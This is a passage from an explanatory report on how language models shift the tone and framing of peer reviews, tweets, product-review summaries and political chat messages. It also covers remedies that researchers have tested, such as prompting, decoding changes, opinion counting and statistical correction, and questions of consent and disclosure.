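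Scores in the AI-written reviews were a full point higher on average. Based on GPT-4o's categorization of the strengths and weaknesses in each review, the AI-written reviews also focused less on clarity, relevance and impact, and more on reproducibility, scalability and practical applications.

Both reviews in a pair concern the same paper, so the gap can't come from differences in paper quality, but it could come from differences between reviewers. Those who ignored the conference's ban on AI-written reviews may have been short of time or unsure of the subject, and might have given a safe, generous score with or without a chatbot. To separate the chatbot's effect from the reviewer's, researchers could compare scores that the same reviewers gave before ChatGPT, or have a model score the papers with no reviewer involved.

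The higher scores suggest that the judgement itself was different, whether it came from the model or the person. Tone probably doesn't explain them, because a model that only softened a reviewer's wording would leave the numerical score unchanged. The change in criteria could have caused the higher scores. If many papers fail because their results don't matter much, a reviewer who rarely considers impact will find fewer reasons to reject them. In Entman's terms this is framing, since it concerns which qualities of the paper the review selects. Some of the difference in criteria may only be vocabulary, though, if models use stock terms such as "scalability" that GPT-4o can easily categorise.

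The comparison left out reviews that a person wrote and a model then polished. Those would be a better test of tone, because the judgement would be the person's own. If polishing made a harsh review read like mild encouragement while the score stayed low, the area chairs who weigh the conference's reviews would have to decide whether to trust the text or the score.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the detector, a commercial program called Pangram, may make errors that could create false patterns. Random errors would make the gap look smaller than it is, because they would put some human reviews in the AI group and some AI reviews in the human group. Errors in one direction are more worrying. The detector might mistake bland, polite human reviews for machine writing, and if those reviews also tend to give higher scores, the errors could create a false gap.

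The detector flagged 21% of roughly 75,000 reviews, or about 15,750. If it wrongly flags 1% of human reviews, around 600 of those flags, or 4%, would be false. Even if the falsely flagged reviews all scored three points above the average, they would add only about 0.1 points to the gap. For false flags to add a full point, the detector would have to be much less accurate than its reputation suggests.

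The damage to the conference comes from AI's uneven effects, as it does with complaints and tweets. If AI raised every review score by one point, the ranking of papers would hardly change. But if it raises only one of a paper's four scores by a point, that paper's average rises by a quarter of a point, while a paper with four human-written reviews gets no increase. That difference could decide whether a paper near the cutoff is accepted.

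### Rewording the data on purpose

Some researchers have models rewrite their data because tidy text is easier to analyse. Xin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Public Response Topics to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, did this to sort 25,027 replies to tweets from the CDC, the US public health agency, posted between May 2020 and November 2022, by topic. Programs that sort text by topic detect words that tend to occur together, and they work poorly on short messages full of slang, typing errors and unfinished sentences.

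The researchers rewrote the replies in two ways. General rephrasing corrected the grammar and completed the fragments, while formal rephrasing turned each reply into the professional English of a public health report. Both kept the replies at about 27 or 28 words on average, so padding was not a problem. The researchers then measured the topics' coherence, which is high when the main words of a topic belong together. Coherence rose from 0.31 for the original replies to 0.50 for the formal versions with one standard sorting method, and from 0.41 to 0.47 with a newer one.

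Part of this gain may arise because a model that replaces many people's slang with its own standard vocabulary makes the same words occur together more often, whether or not the topics match people's concerns any better. Sourati and colleagues count this uniformity as a loss, although it is counted here as an improvement.

Four experts in fields such as health communication and linguistics rated how well both versions of 30 of the replies preserved the meaning, the stance or intent, and the tone. The average was 3.90 out of 5, which is fairly good, but at least a quarter of the ratings were 3 or lower. Formal rephrasing did worse than general rephrasing, which is unsurprising because an angry reply can hardly keep its tone when it is made to sound like a public health report. The formal version also had to spell out what people had left vague, such as who "they" were in "they said". That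 requires guesswork, and a model that takes sarcasm literally, as one did with the tweet about cracking ice, could classify mockery of the agency as support for it.

Losing the anger in replies seems acceptable when the rewritten text is used only to sort them into topics such as vaccines, masks and travel. A furious reply about masks and a calm one belong under the same topic, so the lost anger doesn't affect the result. It would affect any later attempt to find out which topic made people angriest. Xin and colleagues say that the rewritten text is not a neutral replacement for the original, and in the preprint of their study they advise reading both versions together wherever anger, sarcasm or distrust matters to the analysis.

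## Preserving or restoring the original tone

The easiest way to preserve tone is to ask the model to keep it. If that fails, developers can change how the model chooses words or retrain it, and researchers can correct the tone scores afterwards. The remedies tested so far have mostly brought small improvements, and some have made the distortion worse.

### Asking the model to keep the tone

The Warwick team instructed a model to preserve the sentiment of climate tweets, but its paraphrases were still more neutral than the originals. Alessa and colleagues used a similar instruction for summaries, prompting the model to avoid framing bias, cover the middle of the text and "Preserve the original sentiment".

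The table shows the framing-change rate (the share of summaries whose sentiment class differs from the source's) under that prompt and two others. One is the study's ordinary summarising prompt. The other asks the model to fill in blanks for the beginning, middle and end of the text before summarising it, and doesn't mention sentiment.

| Model and texts | Ordinary prompt | "Preserve the original sentiment" | Fill in the blanks |
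|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, reviews | 14.5% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, reviews | 14.9% | 24.0% | 23.8% |
| Phi-3 mini, reviews | 34.5% | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, interviews | 21.9% | 21.0% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, interviews | 22.1% | 20.9% | 22.6% |
| Phi-3 mini, interviews | 26.2% | 24.9% | 25.9% |

Compared with the ordinary prompt, the instruction gave much better results for Phi-3's review summaries and worse results for Llama 3.2's. The fill-in prompt produced almost the same changes, so the words about sentiment probably didn't cause them. Something the special prompts shared, such as their format, is a more likely cause. Compared with the fill-in prompt, the instruction didn't help with reviews and lowered the rate for interviews by only 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points.

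Asking the model to revise its own draft to remove bias and preserve the sentiment worked no better. With Llama 3 8B, the rates were 15.2% for reviews and 21.7% for interviews. The instruction may also be too vague for mixed texts such as the tablet review, where a model could reasonably preserve either the mix of praise and complaints or the final verdict.

### Changing the choice of words

Anyone who can run a model on their own computer can also change the probabilities from which it picks each word. Alessa and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of negative words by 0.3. Suppose a model is completing "The battery is" and gives "poor" a probability of 50%, "average" 30% and "good" 20%. After this change and rescaling to a total of 100%, "poor" has 23%, "average" 46% and "good" 31%.

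With Llama 3 8B, this method cut the framing-change rate for reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%. That was the best result of the 15 methods tested on this model's review summaries, but the difference is only nine reviews in 1,000, and the best of 15 results will often look good by chance. For interviews, the rate rose from 21.9% to 24.9%. This rise is unsurprising because the method pushes every text in the same direction. It can stop a neutral text from turning negative, but it also makes a negative text harder to summarise faithfully, and negative to neutral was already the most common change in interviews.

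With this method, summaries also favoured the beginning of a review more often, which matters for tone if a customer starts with praise and then gets to the complaint. Alessa and colleagues split each review into thirds and found that the share of summaries that resembled the first third clearly more than the middle one rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. The share rose with all 15 methods, to between 11.5% and 22.9%, so the cause may again be a difference in set-up and not the lower weight on negative words.

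Another method runs the model twice at each step, once normally and once with added text that invites the unwanted bias, and then lowers the probability of words that the added text made more likely. This method doesn't assume that the error is always negative. With the same model, the framing-change rate rose to 16.0% for reviews and 25.5% for interviews.

### Counting opinions before summarising them

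A summary of many reviews should also reflect how many customers were happy and how many were not. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) gave models eight reviews and prompted them to count the positive and negative ones, then write a summary that reflects those numbers. The idea comes from psychological research showing that people reason more accurately about "10 out of 100 cases" than about abstract probabilities.

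They tested five models on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly divided between two sides, and the rest were split 75% to 25%. To score a summary, the researchers broke it into single opinions and compared the mix with that of the source texts. Lower scores mean a closer match. Both versions of the prompt in this table also told the model to think step by step:

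| Model | Reviews: score without counting | Change with counting | Tweets: score without counting | Change with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.8 | −4.1 | 36.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.2 | −4.3 | 32.6 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | −0.2 | 35.0 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.0 | +1.0 | 38.4 | −5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | +4.4 | 37.2 | +0.7 |

(The paper's caption calls increases improvements, but its text treats lower scores as fairer.)

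Counting helped in six of the ten cases, but even the largest gains removed only about a seventh of the mismatch. The smallest model did worse. In one example, it skipped the counting, while the larger Llama model counted before summarizing.

Another measure marks each summary as fair or unfair. For tweets, about two-thirds of the summaries were unfair with almost every model, and counting changed that share by about two percentage points at most. Two-thirds is also the share of tweet sets that were unevenly divided, so the models may have described an even split regardless of how opinion was divided in the tweets. That would fit Govers and colleagues' finding that written summaries make divided discussions look balanced.

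The fairest summaries came from a prompt that gave the model the true counts. Huang, Fayek and Zhang treat this as an upper limit, because people rarely have such counts. Star ratings are a reasonable substitute for a shop, but they don't show what customers thought of a particular feature, such as the battery. Correct numbers also don't preserve the strength of feeling, since "Six of eight buyers were dissatisfied" is accurate whether the six were mildly disappointed or furious.

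### Training on human writing

The Warwick team also fine-tuned models to preserve human emotional expression. According to ScienceBlog, the resulting text was closer in sentiment to human writing, but the article gives no figures. Pagan and colleagues had less success with social media replies, where emotional tone still helped identify machine writing even after they trained models on users' messages.

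Matching the overall tone of human writing is also easier than preserving the tone of each text. A model could produce the right number of angry and delighted tweets while softening some angry originals and making some mild ones harsher. Researchers have to compare each rewrite with its source to detect this. And customers usually can't retrain a commercial chatbot.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

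The other Warwick remedy corrects the sentiment scores without changing the text. Warwick Business School describes it as estimating the sentiment of the original tweets from that of the paraphrases. Researchers can have a model rewrite texts whose original scores they know, measure how the scores change, and use those changes to estimate the original scores of other rewritten texts. ScienceBlog reports that the team's predictive models recovered the original sentiment, but does not give the size of the remaining errors.

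Suppose that rewriting turns a score $s$ into $s'$ according to the first equation here. The second reverses it:

$$s' = 0.05 + 0.6s \qquad\qquad s = \frac{s' - 0.05}{0.6}$$

A rewritten complaint that scores −0.31 would then have started at −0.60. But dividing by 0.6 also makes random errors 1.67 times as large, so a typical error of 0.15 in the rewritten scores becomes 0.25 in the recovered scores. The average over many texts is still right, but estimating it as precisely takes about 2.8 times as many texts.

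A statistical model trained to predict the original scores would do slightly better on single texts because its estimates would be closer to the average. If the originals average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its typical error would be 0.22. But pulling estimates toward the average would also distort comparisons between groups. Complaints that originally averaged −0.60 would get an average estimate of −0.48, so a study using these predictions would understate the difference between complaints and other messages.

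A worse problem arises when only some of the texts have been rewritten. Say the true average of a shop's messages is −0.40 and customers used a model for 30% of them. The rewritten messages average 0.05 + 0.6 × (−0.40) = −0.19, and the whole collection averages

$$0.7 \times (-0.40) + 0.3 \times (-0.19) \approx -0.34$$

If the analyst corrects every message as though a model had rewritten it, the average becomes (−0.34 − 0.05)/0.6 = −0.65. That is off by 0.25, whereas the uncorrected average was off by 0.06. With these numbers, correcting every message is better than doing nothing only if a model rewrote more than 62.5% of them.

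The analyst can avoid this by estimating the share of rewritten texts, $p$, even without knowing which texts they are. If $\bar{o}$ is the observed average, the true average is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\bar{o} - 0.05p}{1 - 0.4p}$$

With $p$ = 0.3, this gives −0.40 again. Even an analyst who guessed $p$ = 0.2 would get −0.38, which is closer to −0.40 than the uncorrected figure is. But the formula assumes that people who use a model are, on average, as angry as those who don't. If customers turn to a chatbot mainly when they are too angry to write politely, the formula will underestimate how negative the messages originally were.

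The Warwick test was an easier case because the researchers knew that a model had written every paraphrase and which instructions it had received. A real collection contains text produced by many models and prompts, each with its own effect on tone. A corrected average also can't help a manager answer one softened letter, because it doesn't restore details that the rewrite left out, such as the three-week wait for the lamp.

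### What product designers can do

A site that shows AI summaries can place the original reviews first. Some experimental evidence supports this, because people who had already read reviews changed their minds little after reading a summary. But many shoppers want a summary so they can avoid reading the reviews, so moving it down the page might make it less useful.

Sites can also show the spread of opinions, such as the percentages of satisfied and dissatisfied buyers. In the political discussions that Govers and colleagues tested, percentages made readers conform to the majority, but following the majority may be sensible when buying a lamp.

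Linking each claim in a summary to a quotation would let readers see how strongly a customer felt, but nobody seems to have tested whether such links correct readers' impressions of tone. The links would expose invented claims but not omissions, and even accurate summaries can change the tone, as Edge's summaries of the news did.

The University of Delaware Sensify Lab (2026) proposes designs that show readers alternative ways of framing a story, or perspectives that the text leaves out. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested something similar. In two preregistered experiments, a bot followed chatroom discussions and added missing arguments. The range of arguments grew, and telling participants that the bot was an AI made no significant difference. The experiments don't show whether adding a missing complaint would correct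 the impression left by a flattering summary.

### Changing the tone on purpose

Sometimes the aim is a milder tone. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Discourse* (2025) found that models' replies in climate discussions were mostly neutral and less extreme than people's, and proposes using models to calm such discussions. The best-known test of the general idea is *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023).

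In an October 2022 experiment, 1,574 Americans chatted online, each paired with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, the chat program held back some of one person's messages and offered three alternatives written by GPT-3. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or send the original.

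Participants accepted 1,798 of the 2,742 suggestions, about two-thirds. (The paper also reports 899 replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798. The acceptance rate would be one-third if only acceptances were counted twice, but still two-thirds if suggestions were too.) The new messages contained more positive emotion, agreement and acknowledgement than the ones they replaced.

The partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher. Their willingness to respect opponents' right to express their views rose by 2.5 points, and by about 6 points in conversations with all four planned suggestions. The people who received the suggestions showed a similar rise in respect for opponents but did not rate the conversation higher. Neither group changed its views on gun laws more than people in ordinary conversations did. The researchers found no lasting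 effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

Argyle and colleagues also checked that the rewording had not changed the topics of the messages. This is a weaker test than checking that each writer's position was preserved, since a message can switch sides on background checks without changing topic. The main safeguard was that the writers read each suggestion before sending it.

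Later work helps to explain why the partners benefited. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) asked 3,303 people in the US and UK to state a political opinion, and had a language model argue against it. A respectful counterargument raised the share of high-quality replies by 9 percentage points compared with a disrespectful one. Using evidence instead of emotion raised it by 6 points, and signalling openness to compromise by 5. Part of the effect of tone comes from how quality was measured, because a reply had to be respectful to count as high-quality and people tended to answer in the tone they had received. As in the gun-law experiment, political attitudes didn't change.

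*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that ChatGPT reduced hostility in replies to both political allies and opponents. But it encouraged replies that matched the political leaning of the post they answered, which increased ideological polarisation. A platform that measured only hostility would not detect this increase.

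### Consent, visibility and the option to refuse

A milder tone is not a distortion if the writer chooses it. If the customer with the broken lamp sees a polite version beside the angry one and sends the polite one, the shop gets the letter the customer wanted to send. But if the shop's software softens the complaint before the manager reads it, the customer hasn't agreed to the change, and the manager doesn't know the original was angrier.

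Argyle and colleagues gave writers this choice for every suggestion. In the experiment in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026), GPT-4.1 suggested humbler wording, and participants could also choose whether to post the suggestion, their own comment or a mixture of the two. But clicking "accept" is weak evidence of consent if the writer doesn't notice what has changed. In the grammar correction that Abdulhai and colleagues describe, the model reversed a writer's judgement of self-driving cars. Highlighting every altered phrase would make such a change easier to catch.

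It is less clear what the recipient should know. In the gun-law experiment, only the person who received suggestions saw the tutorial explaining them, so the partner who felt understood may not have known that GPT-3 had supplied the words. Disclosure did not weaken the effect of the bot that Vuk and colleagues tested, but that bot was not writing on another person's behalf. People may react differently when they learn that a program worded someone's sympathy, since Hohenstein and colleagues found that people saw their partners as less cooperative when they suspected them of using suggested replies.

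The option to refuse also means little if refusing puts the writer at a disadvantage. According to *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), platforms routinely moderate and rank comments by how constructive they are. If a platform's ranking favours the milder wording that its own writing tool suggests, people who keep their angry wording may reach fewer readers.
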